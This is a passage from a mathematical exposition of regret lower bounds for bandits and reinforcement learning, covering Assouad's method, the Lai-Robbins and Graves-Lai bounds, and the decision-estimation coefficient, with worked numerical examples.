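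$$\mathbb E_\theta[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\;\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\big(1-\pi_i^t\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)\big)\Big].$$

A round is wrong for coordinate $i$ if $\pi_i^t$ is zero or has the opposite sign to $\theta_i$. Each wrong round adds at least $1/\sqrt T$ to the loss on that coordinate. Let $p_i(\theta)$ be the probability, when $\theta$ is the true parameter, that at least half of the rounds are wrong for coordinate $i$. The expected loss on coordinate $i$ is then at least $p_i(\theta)\sqrt T/2$.

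Now flip the sign of $\theta_i$, leave the other entries alone, and call the result $\theta'$. The mean reward of any decision changes by at most $2/\sqrt T$, so each round adds at most $(2/\sqrt T)^2/2=2/T$ to the KL divergence between the two histories, and all $T$ rounds together add at most 2. A learner that is wrong about $\theta_i$ in fewer than half of the rounds is wrong about $\theta_i'$ in more than half. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality therefore gives

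$$p_i(\theta)+p_i(\theta')\ \ge\ \tfrac12e^{-2}.$$

The inequality leaves open which of the two vectors is the hard one, and the answer may differ from one coordinate to the next. Averaging over all $2^d$ sign vectors gets around this. Flipping sign $i$ sorts the vectors into pairs, and within each pair the two probabilities average at least $e^{-2}/4$, so the average of $p_i(\theta)$ over all the vectors is at least $e^{-2}/4$ too. The same average works for every coordinate, so the $d$ losses add up:

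$$\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_\theta\mathbb E_\theta[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\ \ge\ d\cdot\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{-2}}{4}=\frac{e^{-2}}{8}\,d\sqrt T\ \approx\ 0.017\,d\sqrt T.$$

At least one $\theta$ has regret at least as large as the average, which proves the bound. This is Assouad's method from statistics, which places the hard problems at the corners of a hypercube, compares neighbouring corners, and sums the errors over the coordinates.

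For $d=100$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$, the entries of $\theta$ are $\pm0.001$, the best decision earns 0.1 per round, and any learner's regret is at least about 1,690 on some $\theta$. A learner that guesses every sign by coin flip would have an expected regret of 100,000.

The textbook constant $e^{-2}/8$ is correct but far from the best that the method gives. Take entries $\pm c/\sqrt T$ instead. A flip now produces a divergence of at most $2c^2$, and by Pinsker's inequality a total variation distance of at most $c$. Instead of asking whether half of the rounds are wrong, compare the expected value of $\sum_t\pi_i^t$ under $\theta$ and $\theta'$. This sum lies between $-T$ and $T$, so the two expectations differ by at most $2Tc$, and the losses on coordinate $i$ under the two vectors add up to at least $2c(1-c)\sqrt T$. With $c=1/2$ the bound becomes

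$$\mathbb E_\theta[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\ \ge\ \tfrac14\,d\sqrt T$$

for some $\theta$. That is 25,000 in the example, or half of what coin flipping loses against entries of this size.

The result does not require normal noise either. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) applies the same argument to rewards of 0 or 1 whose success probability is close to some $\delta$, and obtains $d\sqrt{T\delta}/(8\sqrt2)$, which is about 4,400 here for $\delta=1/4$. The bound then extends to a class of Markov decision processes.

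An ordinary bandit with $d$ arms is easier because each mistake involves only one arm. In the cube, the learner guesses all $d$ signs in every round, and the regret from its wrong guesses adds up. Each round also gives it information about all the signs, but never enough to determine any one of them.

### Why two models give only √(dT)

The lower bound for $A$ arms used a reference model and one alternative chosen based on the algorithm. The same method works on the cube but gives a weaker bound.

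Take $\theta=0$ as the reference, so that every decision earns 0 on average. As alternatives take $\theta_s=s/(2\sqrt{dT})$, where $s$ is a vector of signs. If $s$ is random, the average of $\langle\pi,s\rangle^2$ is $\sum_i\pi_i^2$, which is at most $d$. The KL divergence between the histories, averaged over $s$, is therefore at most

$$\frac12\cdot T\cdot\frac{d}{4dT}=\frac18.$$

Some $s$ has a divergence no larger than this average, and $-s$ has the same divergence as $s$. For at least one of the two, the algorithm's average decision under the reference earns at most 0. The total variation distance is at most 1/4, so under that alternative the algorithm's expected total reward is at most $\frac14\sqrt{dT}$. The best decision earns $\frac12\sqrt{dT}$, so the regret is at least $\frac14\sqrt{dT}$. In the example this is 2,500 instead of 25,000.

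For risk, no choice of the two models gives a lower bound of the right order. Suppose the learner plays a random corner of the cube in every round. If the alternative's parameter differs from the reference's by a vector $v$ of length $\|v\|_2$, the divergence after $T$ rounds is $T\|v\|_2^2/2$. Keeping this below 1/2 requires $\|v\|_2\le1/\sqrt T$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the two models then disagree about the mean reward of any decision by at most $\sqrt{d/T}$, so the reference's best decision has a risk of at most $2\sqrt{d/T}$ under the alternative. The true minimax risk is larger, of order $d/\sqrt T$.

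Chen and colleagues estimate that reaching risk $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, while a two-point argument gives a lower bound of only order $d/\varepsilon^2$. With constants set to one, $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are 100 million and 1 million rounds.

The two-point argument misses this factor because it measures only how hard it is to detect that $\theta$ differs from the reference, which is easier than identifying the true vector among $2^d$ candidates. In the earlier example with entries of $\pm0.0005$ and $d=100$, a learner that plays a million random corners can decide between $\theta=0$ and one given sign vector with an error probability below 1 percent. But if it has to find the signs itself, the natural estimate of each $\theta_i$ has a standard deviation of about 0.001, twice the size of the entry, so it gets about 31 of the 100 signs wrong.

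Assouad's method captures the number of samples needed to learn many coordinates at once because it makes a separate comparison for each coordinate. One can also recover this number by counting how many bits the rewards reveal about $\theta$, as *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (Xu, 2026) does for the cube.

### How the answer depends on the action set

The proof relied on the shape of the cube, and other shapes can give other rates. An ordinary bandit with $d$ arms is a linear bandit whose decisions are the $d$ unit vectors and whose $\theta$ lists the arms' mean rewards. The learner still faces $d$ unknown numbers, but the best decision collects only one of them, so errors on different coordinates no longer add together. *On the Complexity of Bandit Linear Optimization* (Shamir, 2014) proves lower bounds of order $\sqrt{dT}$ for the simplex (all weighted averages of the unit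 vectors) and $d\sqrt T$ for the cube, and known algorithms match both up to logarithmic factors.

For a fixed set of $K$ decisions, an algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, up to further logarithms. It plays a few decisions chosen so that their rewards give a good estimate of $\theta$ in every relevant direction, drops the decisions that are clearly worse, and repeats. The cube has $2^d$ corners, so $\log K$ is about $0.7d$ and the guarantee is again of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. This agrees with the lower bound, whose proof holds unchanged if the learner may play only corners.

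For the whole cube, *Towards minimax policies for online linear optimization with bandit feedback* (2012) gives an algorithm whose computing time per round is linear in $d$. If all rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, its regret is at most $2d\sqrt{3T\log2}$, about $2.9\,d\sqrt T$, even when an opponent picks a new parameter vector every round.

On the unit ball the regret is still of order $d\sqrt T$, as Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis proved in 2010. The squares $\pi_i^2$ add up to at most 1, so playing one coordinate more leaves less for the others, but this does not lower the rate as it does for the simplex. Over $T$ rounds the squares add up to at most $T$, or about $T/d$ for each coordinate. The entries of $\theta$ can therefore be of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, which is $\sqrt d$ times as large as on the cube, while their signs remain hard to find. The best decision points in the direction of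 $\theta$ and earns $\|\theta\|_2$, which is again of order $d/\sqrt T$ per round.

The loss again splits over coordinates. For a decision of length 1, it equals $\|\theta\|_2/2$ times the squared distance to the best decision. *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets* (2026) uses this identity to analyse algorithms on the sphere. Because the learner may concentrate on a few coordinates, the proof counts losses on coordinate $i$ only until $\sum_t(\pi_i^t)^2$ reaches a threshold. *On the Minimax Regret for Linear Bandits* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) extends the method to the unit balls of all $\ell_p$ norms with $1<p<\infty$.

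Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, have since sharpened the result for the ball and for every ellipsoid. On the unit ball in $d+2$ dimensions, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a parameter of length $B$, they show that every algorithm has regret of at least

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\sigma d\sqrt T}{16},\ \frac{BT}{4}\Big\}$$

on some $\theta$. For $d=100$, $T=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$ this is 6,250 whenever $B$ is above 0.025, and for shorter parameters there is simply less reward to lose. Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook proof for the ball uses only parameters very close to zero, so it does not show how the difficulty depends on the length of $\theta$. Zhang and colleagues find a hard parameter near every $\theta$ of length $B$, at a distance that shrinks as $T$ grows.

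Their matching algorithm first estimates the length of $\theta$, uses the estimate to decide how long to explore, and then commits to one decision. Its regret is of order $\sigma d\sqrt T+dB$, with no logarithmic factors, and it runs in polynomial time. OFUL, the standard algorithm that plays the most promising decision within a confidence region, has extra logarithmic factors in its regret bound. On the ball, it must also solve an optimisation problem in every round, and Zhang and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for solving it.

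### Noise and changing menus

The lower bounds of order $d\sqrt T$ for the unit ball assume additive noise, whose variance is the same for every decision. *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Parameter Noise* (Ezer, Peled-Cohen and Mansour, 2026) studies rewards $\langle\pi^t,\theta^t\rangle$, where each round has a fresh vector $\theta^t$ drawn from a fixed distribution. This roughly describes an advertiser who shows each ad to a random user. In this model, the regret on the unit ball drops to order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

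The rate is lower because rewards must stay between $-1$ and 1 for every decision in the ball, which limits the variances of the $d$ entries of $\theta^t$ to a total of 4. A typical entry then has variance at most about $4/d$, so a learner that plays the $i$-th unit vector measures the mean of $\theta_i^t$ with far less noise than in the additive model. Ezer and colleagues reach the lower rate with a simple explore-then-exploit algorithm. For $\ell_p$ balls with $p>2$, whose shape is closer to a cube, they prove a lower bound that is again of order $d\sqrt T$ when the largest reward variance is constant.

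In many applications the action set changes from round to round, as when a news site has new articles to recommend. Jin (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets*, lets each set of $K$ actions depend on the full history. Up to logarithms, the minimax regret is then of order $K^{1/4}\sqrt{dT}$ for $K\le d$ and $T\ge d^2$. It is $d^{3/4}\sqrt T$ for larger sets whose size is polynomial in $d$, and reaches $d\sqrt T$ once $\log K$ is of order $d$. With a fixed action set of polynomial size, regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ is achievable, so letting these larger sets depend on the history increases the regret by a factor of $d^{1/4}$, about 3 for $d=100$.

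An algorithm with the optimal regret rate on the worst action set can still do badly on others. For every large $T$, Xu constructs a set of $T+1$ decisions in $T$ dimensions on which one version of LinUCB, the extension of UCB to linear rewards, has regret above the minimax value by a factor of order $T^\alpha$, for any fixed $\alpha < 1/4$. The set contains many directions with almost no reward, which inflate the algorithm's exploration bonus and lead it to use its rounds on decisions it could have ignored with little added regret.

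## Bounds for one fixed problem and the algorithms they cover

In every lower bound so far, the hard problem depends on the algorithm. These bounds don't determine how much regret a good learner must have on one particular problem, such as choosing between two treatments whose average effects differ by 0.1. No useful bound for a fixed problem holds for every algorithm, because a learner that always picks the first treatment has zero regret when that treatment is better, even though it loses 0.1 in every round when the second is better. Lower bounds for a fixed problem therefore have to exclude such learners.

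Lower bounds for one fixed problem usually cover only consistent algorithms. An algorithm is consistent on a class $\mathcal M$ if, for every model in $\mathcal M$ and every $p>0$, its expected regret grows more slowly than $T^p$. UCB is consistent on ordinary bandits because its regret on any fixed problem grows like $\log T$. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner that explores in about $T^{2/3}$ rounds is not consistent, although its average regret per round goes to zero.

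### The Lai-Robbins theorem

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, found the exact price of consistency for ordinary bandits. Let arm 1 be the only best arm, let $P_j$ be the reward distribution of arm $j$, and let $\Delta_j$ be its gap to arm 1. All the $P_j$ come from one family with a single unknown parameter, such as normal distributions with a known variance. Within the family the KL divergence varies continuously, and for every mean there is a slightly higher one. Every consistent algorithm then satisfies

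$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]}{\log T}\ \ge\ \sum_{j:\,\Delta_j>0}\frac{\Delta_j}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_j\,\|\,P_1)}.$$

A short modern proof uses the change of measure from the bandit bounds above. Call the true model $M$, and let $M'$ be the same model except that arm $j$ now beats arm 1 by a small amount $\varepsilon$, no larger than the smallest gap in $M$. Let $E$ be the event that the algorithm plays arm 1 in at most half of the rounds. If $E$ happens under $M$, or fails to happen under $M'$, the algorithm loses at least $\varepsilon T/2$. Writing $R$ and $R'$ for the expected regrets under the two models, we get

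$$\mathbb P^{M}(E)+\mathbb P^{M'}(E^c)\ \le\ \frac{2(R+R')}{\varepsilon T}.$$

By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality the left side is at least $\frac12e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the divergence between the two histories. Since the models differ only at arm $j$, $D$ equals the expected number of plays of arm $j$ under $M$ times the divergence per play. Hence

$$\mathbb E^{M}[N_j]\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(j)\,\|\,M'(j)\big)\ \ge\ \log\frac{\varepsilon T}{4(R+R')}.$$

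Consistency makes $R+R'$ smaller than $T^p$ for large $T$, so the right side is at least $(1-p)\log T$ minus a constant. Letting $T$ go to infinity, and then $p$ and $\varepsilon$ to zero, gives at least $\log T/D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_j\|P_1)$ plays of arm $j$ to leading order. Each play adds $\Delta_j$ to the regret, and summing over the arms proves the theorem. Lai and Robbins worked directly with the likelihood ratio and proved the stronger result that the probability that a consistent learner plays arm $j$ less than, say, 90 percent of the required number of times goes to zero.

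*Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (Wagenmaker and Foster, 2023) defines consistency as regret that grows more slowly than $T$. A learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ on $M'$ meets this definition, but the right side above is then about $\frac12\log T$, so the proof gives only half of the constant.

Suppose two arms have normal rewards with variance 1 and means that differ by 0.1. Each play of the worse arm contributes $0.1^2/2=0.005$ to the divergence, so a consistent learner must play it about $200\log T$ times, for a regret of about $20\log T$. For $T=1{,}000{,}000$, that is 2,763 plays and a regret of 276. For $T=1{,}000$, the formula gives 1,382 plays, which is more than the number of rounds. It also gives a regret of 138, although always playing the worse arm would give a regret of only 100. The theorem is asymptotic, and $T$ may have to be large before the formula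 is accurate.

The last inequality in the proof holds at every $T$, but it is much weaker than the asymptotic bound. Suppose a learner's expected regret over a million rounds is at most 300 whichever of the two arms is better by 0.1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the divergence per play is 0.02 and the right side is about 3.7, so the learner must play the worse arm at least 187 times on average. This gives a regret of at least about 19, compared with 276 from the asymptotic bound.

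Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, found the same gap between theory and practice in bandit problems built from published film ratings. Asymptotically optimal algorithms had less regret than the limiting formula at every horizon tested, and the finite-horizon bound guaranteed far fewer plays than the algorithms made. Part of the slack in the finite-horizon bound comes from the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality. An intermediate step in its proof gives a sharper lower bound, $1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ with $\rho=\int\sqrt{pq}$, on the sum of the two error probabilities. For small gaps, using this bound nearly halves the exponent $D$ if the learner fixes its plays in advance, so the bound on the errors shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. For standard adaptive algorithms on the film data, the exponent was smaller only by a factor between 1.03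 and 1.40 at $T=3{,}000$.

### The cheapest way to rule out the alternatives

The proof needs little change when the arms are related. For any alternative $M'$ with a different best decision, the plays of a consistent learner must add up to a divergence of about $\log T$ from $M$. Graves and Lai turned this into an optimization problem in 1997. Let $\Delta^M(\pi)$ be the gap of decision $\pi$, and let $\eta_\pi\log T$ be the number of times the learner plays it. The program is

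$$\mathrm{glc}(\mathcal M,M)=\inf_{\eta\ge0}\ \sum_\pi\eta_\pi\,\Delta^M(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\pi\eta_\pi\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\pi)\,\|\,M'(\pi)\big)\ge1$$

for every $M'\in\mathcal M$ in which $\pi_M$ is not optimal. Its value, the Graves-Lai coefficient, is the least regret, per unit of $\log T$, with which a learner could rule out all these alternatives if it knew $M$ and only had to prove that $\pi_M$ is best. For finitely many decisions, every consistent algorithm has regret of at least $\mathrm{glc}(\mathcal M,M)\log T$ up to lower-order terms, and some algorithm attains this on every model with a unique best decision.

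When the arms are unrelated and rewards are normal with variance 1, the hardest alternative for a suboptimal arm $j$ raises its mean to just above the best arm's mean. The constraint becomes $\eta_j\Delta_j^2/2\ge1$, so arm $j$ contributes $2/\Delta_j$ to the objective, and the optimal value is the Lai-Robbins sum $\sum_{j:\Delta_j>0}2/\Delta_j$.

Playing the best decision adds no regret, so $\eta_{\pi_M}$ can be arbitrarily large. This means that only alternatives with the same observation distribution as $M$ at that decision force the learner to incur regret. Suppose $\mathcal M$ contains only two models, one with means 3/4 and 1/2 and the other with the means swapped. Playing the best arm is enough to tell them apart, so the coefficient is zero and regret need not grow like $\log T$. The bound for a fixed problem therefore depends on which other models are in $\mathcal M$.

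The program can be difficult to solve, but some structures have a closed-form solution, including classical, unimodal and dueling bandits (*Multimodal Bandits*, 2025). In a unimodal bandit, where the mean rewards have a single peak, the optimal strategy searches only locally. With several peaks, local search is no longer optimal and the set of allowed allocations is highly non-convex, but *Multimodal Bandits* gives a tractable algorithm.

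### A bad arm worth playing

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, give a linear bandit in which the program recommends an arm that is plainly bad. The parameter is $\theta=(1,0)$, the noise is normal with variance 1, and there are three arms:

$$x_1=(1,0),\qquad x_2=(0,1),\qquad x_3=(1-\varepsilon,\ \alpha\varepsilon),$$

with $\alpha>1$ and a small $\varepsilon$. Arm 1 is best, arm 3 is worse by only $\varepsilon$, and arm 2 earns nothing, so each play of it costs 1.

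Playing arm 1 determines the first coordinate of $\theta$ without incurring regret. Arm 3 would be the best arm if the second coordinate were slightly above $1/\alpha$. This change would shift the mean of arm 3 by only $\varepsilon$, so ruling it out by playing arm 3 takes $(2/\varepsilon^2)\log T$ plays and incurs $(2/\varepsilon)\log T$ regret. It would shift the mean of arm 2 by $1/\alpha$, so ruling it out by playing arm 2 takes $2\alpha^2\log T$ plays and incurs $2\alpha^2\log T$ regret.

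With $\alpha=2$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$, a learner that relies on arm 2 plays it about 110 times and incurs a regret of about 110. A learner that relies on arm 3 needs about 276,000 plays and incurs a regret of about 2,760. Removing arm 2, the worst arm, therefore makes the regret about 25 times as large.

Optimistic algorithms do not play arm 2 enough, because they play an arm only while some parameter in their confidence set makes it the best one. Suppose this set lies within the standard ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate, with squared radius $\beta\log T$, and contains the true parameter with high probability. After about $4\beta\log T$ plays of arm 2, no parameter in the set gives it a reward above 1, while the highest reward the set allows for arm 1 is still at least 1, so the algorithm stops playing arm 2. Lattimore and Szepesvári set $\alpha=8\beta$, for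 which the program's solution has $128\beta^2\log T$ plays of arm 2. The algorithm must then get the missing information from arm 3, and its regret is of order $\log T/\varepsilon$. The ratio of this regret to the optimal regret grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

The lower bound in this example applies to all consistent algorithms, but the failure applies only to optimistic algorithms with such confidence sets. A less formal argument in the same paper extends the failure to Thompson sampling, which samples a parameter from its posterior and plays the best arm for that parameter. Lattimore and Szepesvári also give an algorithm that attains the optimal constant. It explores briefly, solves the program with the estimated gaps, and follows the resulting plan. If later data contradict the estimates, it discards everything and runs UCB. They call this strategy "extraordinarily naive"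 and do not claim that it performs well at realistic horizons.

### How long the learner needs to find the plan

The Graves-Lai coefficient is computed as if the learner already knew which plays are informative. The regret from finding this out appears only in the lower-order terms, which grow polynomially with the number of decisions in the best earlier bound for general classes. A reinforcement learning problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps has about $10^{15}$ policies, each of which counts as a decision. Even if the lower-order terms grew only linearly, $\log T$ would have to be of order $10^{15}$ before the leading term dominated.

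Wagenmaker and Foster give an example in which finding the informative arm takes many plays. A bandit has $A$ ordinary arms and $N$ extra arms whose reward is always 0. Playing one particular extra arm reveals the best ordinary arm with probability at least 9/10, while each of the others returns the name of a random ordinary arm. A learner that knew the useful arm would need only a few plays of it, so the coefficient stays bounded however large $A$ is and however small the gaps are. A learner that doesn't know it needs on the order of $N$ plays with reward 0 to find it. Neither the coefficient nor the minimax regret, which is at most of order $\sqrt{AT}$, reflects $N$.

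Their allocation-estimation coefficient measures the search. For a reference model $\bar M$ it is

$$\mathrm{aec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\inf_{\lambda,\,\omega}\ \sup_{M}\ \frac{1}{\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\omega}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar M(\pi)\,\|\,M(\pi))\big]},$$

where $\lambda$ and $\omega$ are distributions over decisions. The supremum runs over the models in $\mathcal M$ for which $\lambda$ is not within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of an optimal Graves-Lai allocation. Here $\lambda$ is the plan, and $\omega$ is the way to explore in order to check it. The value is roughly the number of rounds that $\omega$ needs to tell $\bar M$ from every model that would call for a different plan.

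Wagenmaker and Foster's algorithm, AE², plays the decision it estimates to be best once the data rule out the alternatives, and otherwise plays a mixture of $\lambda$ and $\omega$. Under regularity conditions, its regret is at most $(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{glc}\cdot\log T$ plus terms that depend on the new coefficient. A refined version has lower-order terms polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$ for finite MDPs in which every transition has some minimum probability.

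The matching lower bounds differ in which algorithms they cover:

- For every algorithm, whatever its regret, $T$ must be at least of the order of the coefficient, up to problem-dependent factors, before the algorithm can reliably name a near-optimal allocation on every model.
- For algorithms whose regret is within a factor of two of the Graves-Lai value on every model, it is $\log T$ that must be this large, with the coefficient restricted to models that playing the best decision cannot tell apart. Such algorithms can afford only about $\log T$ plays of bad decisions. With $N=100$ extra arms and constants set to one, this means about $e^{100}$ rounds, or $10^{43}$.
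- For algorithms with near-optimal expected regret and a controlled second moment of regret, a similar requirement on $\log^3T$ follows without asking the algorithm to name an allocation.

The last result needs its extra condition because an algorithm's play counts must approach an optimal allocation on average, but not necessarily in each run. Wagenmaker and Foster could not rule out an odd algorithm that has low expected regret without learning that allocation in most runs.

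### Reinforcement learning, and fixing only the gap

In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Boone and Maillard extend the theory to MDPs without episodes in which every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Every consistent learner has regret of at least $K(M)\log T$ to leading order, where the constant $K(M)$ depends on the MDP and is hard to compute in general. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm that attains this bound asymptotically on every such MDP.

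Another approach fixes only the size of the smallest gap. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study linear MDPs, whose transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. Let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest positive loss from one wrong action, with rewards of up to 1 per step. They show that for every algorithm, consistent or not, some linear MDP with this gap forces an expected regret of order at least

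$$\frac{dH^3\log T}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

over $T$ episodes. No condition on the algorithm is necessary because the hard MDP may depend on it. The proof pairs up environments in which the same action is bad in one and optimal in the other. A learner that tries the action often loses reward in one environment, and a learner that rarely tries it cannot recognise the other.

The bound requires $T\ge(dH^3/\Delta_{\min}^2)^2$, which is $10^{12}$ episodes for $d=H=10$ and $\Delta_{\min}=0.1$. It is consistent with earlier high-probability regret bounds that do not grow with $T$. Those bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ and grow with $\log(1/\delta)$. Converting them into bounds on expected regret means taking $\delta$ of order $1/T$, which makes them grow with $\log T$.

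Another lower bound in the same work, of order $d^2H^3/\Delta_{\min}$, covers only algorithms that fit values by regression and keep adding an ellipsoidal bonus for uncertainty. LSVI-UCB++, one of these algorithms, matches it up to logarithms and a term that does not depend on the gap. This kind of optimism may cause the extra factor of $d$, or the general bound may be too low. Since the narrower bound has no $\log T$, it exceeds the general one only when $d$ is larger than $\log T$, with constants set to one.

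Minimax bounds also hold for every algorithm, but the hard problem, including its gap, can change with the horizon $T$. For two arms, the hard problem's gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$. The Lai-Robbins formula then gives a regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$, which is more than any learner can incur at that gap. With the gap fixed at 0.1, however, an asymptotically optimal learner has a regret of only about 460 after ten billion rounds, while the two-arm minimax lower bound is about 3,800.

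An algorithm can therefore be close to optimal by one standard and far from it by the other, as optimism is on linear bandits.

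## Weighing lost reward against information gained

The proofs of minimax bounds so far all start from hard models found by hand, with raised arms, bumps in cells, or flipped signs. A new class of problems would need new hard models. The offset decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns the search for them into an optimization problem that has the same form for every class.

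### A game between a learner and an opponent

Fix a reference model $\bar M$ and a number $\gamma>0$. The learner picks a distribution $p$ over the decisions in $\Pi$. The opponent sees $p$ and picks a model $M$ from the class. The learner pays the expected regret of $p$ under $M$ and gets back $\gamma$ times the squared Hellinger distance between the data that $M$ and $\bar M$ would produce. The coefficient is the value of this game:

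$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\inf_{p}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

As before, $f^M(\pi)$ is the mean reward of $\pi$ under $M$, $\pi_M$ is the best decision under $M$, and $M(\pi)$ is the distribution of the reward and observation. One can think of $\bar M$ as the learner's current guess. The number $\gamma$ is the weight on information, so a larger $\gamma$ penalizes the opponent more for picking a model that the data would easily distinguish from the guess. The coefficient of the class, $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M)$, is the largest value over reference models in $\mathcal M$.

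Suppose there are ten arms with rewards of 0 or 1, and every arm has mean 1/2 under $\bar M$. Let $\gamma=300$, and let the opponent raise the mean of one arm by any amount $\Delta$. The learner wants to minimize its expected regret minus $\gamma$ times the expected squared distance. If it always plays arm 1, the opponent raises the mean of arm 2 to 1. The learner gets no information about arm 2, so the objective is 1/2. If the learner plays all arms equally often, its expected regret is $0.9\,\Delta$ and the expected squared distance is about $\Delta^2/10$, so the objective is about $0.9\,\Delta-30\,\Delta^2$. The opponent maximizes this at $\Delta=0.015$, where it is about 0.0068. The learner cannot do better, because for any fixed $\Delta$ the objective averaged over the ten possible raised arms is the same for every $p$.

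With $A$ arms the same calculation gives $\Delta=(A-1)/(2\gamma)$ and a value of about $(A-1)^2/(4A\gamma)$. An opponent who may pick any reward distributions can force a slightly higher value, but Foster and colleagues show that it never exceeds $A/(4\gamma)$.

The coefficient is smaller when each decision gives the learner more information. If the learner also sees the reward every other arm would have given, it can play the best arm of the reference model, and the coefficient is of order $1/\gamma$ for any number of arms. In reinforcement learning, observing the trajectory has a similar effect. For finite MDPs the coefficient is a polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$ divided by $\gamma$, whereas a learner that saw only the total reward of each episode could need a number of episodes exponential in $H$.

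The distribution of the reward noise can also carry information. In the earlier bandit, for example, the special arm pays only 0 or 1 while the other arms pay normally distributed rewards. The Hellinger distance accounts for how much one play of the special arm reveals, while a measure that compared only mean rewards would not.

### The modulus of continuity

The coefficient has a forerunner in classical statistics, which Donoho and Liu developed in papers from 1987 and 1991. A statistician has $T$ independent draws from an unknown distribution $P$ in a family $\mathcal P$ and wants to estimate a number $\theta(P)$, such as the mean. The modulus of continuity is the largest change in this number between two distributions that are close in Hellinger distance:

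$$\omega(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{|\theta(P)-\theta(Q)|:\ P,Q\in\mathcal P,\ D_{\mathrm H}(P,Q)\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

No test can reliably separate two distributions at distance $c/\sqrt T$, for a small constant $c$, from $T$ draws, so no estimator can have a worst-case error below the order of $\omega(c/\sqrt T)$. For the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is about $2\varepsilon$, which gives the usual rate of $1/\sqrt T$. For the upper end of a uniform distribution on $[0,\theta]$ with $\theta\le1$, $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is about $\varepsilon^2$, which gives a rate of $1/T$.

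Foster and Rakhlin explain how the modulus changes when the learner collects its own data. It now measures the regret of the learner's own distribution $p$. The distance between models also depends on $p$, because the learner only sees the outcomes of its own decisions. The opponent picks the model after seeing $p$, just as the alternative in the bandit proof depends on the algorithm. The offset coefficient also penalizes distance, whereas the modulus sets a fixed limit on it. The constrained coefficient of 2023 restores the limit.

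### From the game to expected regret

Write $g^M(\pi)=f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)$ for the loss from decision $\pi$ under $M$. Fix an algorithm, and let $p_{\bar M}$ be its average profile when $\bar M$ is true. This profile is one of the distributions available to the learner in the game, so the opponent has a reply $M$ with

$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p_{\bar M}}[g^M(\pi)]\ \ge\ \mathrm{dec}_\gamma+\gamma I,\qquad I=\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p_{\bar M}}\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi))\big].$$

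The left side combines the algorithm's behaviour under $\bar M$ with the losses under $M$. But if $M$ is true, the algorithm's profile is $p_M$, so the proof needs a change of measure. For a quantity between 0 and $b$, the earlier inequality has an error term of $4b$ times the squared Hellinger distance between the two histories. That squared distance is at most $7TI$, so the error is at most $28\,bTI$. Losses can be as large as 1, and an error of $28\,TI$ would be much larger than the term $\gamma I$, since the useful values of $\gamma$ are of order $\sqrt{AT}$ for a bandit.

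Localization removes this problem by letting the opponent choose only from

$$\mathcal M^\infty_\varepsilon(\bar M)=\big\{M\in\mathcal M:\ |g^M(\pi)-g^{\bar M}(\pi)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for all }\pi\big\},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\gamma}{28\,T}.$$

Every model whose mean rewards are all within $\varepsilon/2$ of those of $\bar M$ belongs to this set. Let $h$ be the positive part of $g^M-g^{\bar M}$. It lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ and never exceeds $g^M$, so the error is now at most $\gamma I$, and

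$$\mathbb E_{p_{\bar M}}[g^M]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{p_{\bar M}}[g^{\bar M}]+\mathbb E_{p_{\bar M}}[h]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{p_{\bar M}}[g^{\bar M}]+3\,\mathbb E_{p_M}[g^M]+\gamma I.$$

Combining the two displays cancels $\gamma I$ and shows that the coefficient is at most the average regret per round under $\bar M$ plus three times that under $M$. The expected regret on one of the two models is therefore at least $\frac T4\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M^\infty_\varepsilon(\bar M),\bar M)$.

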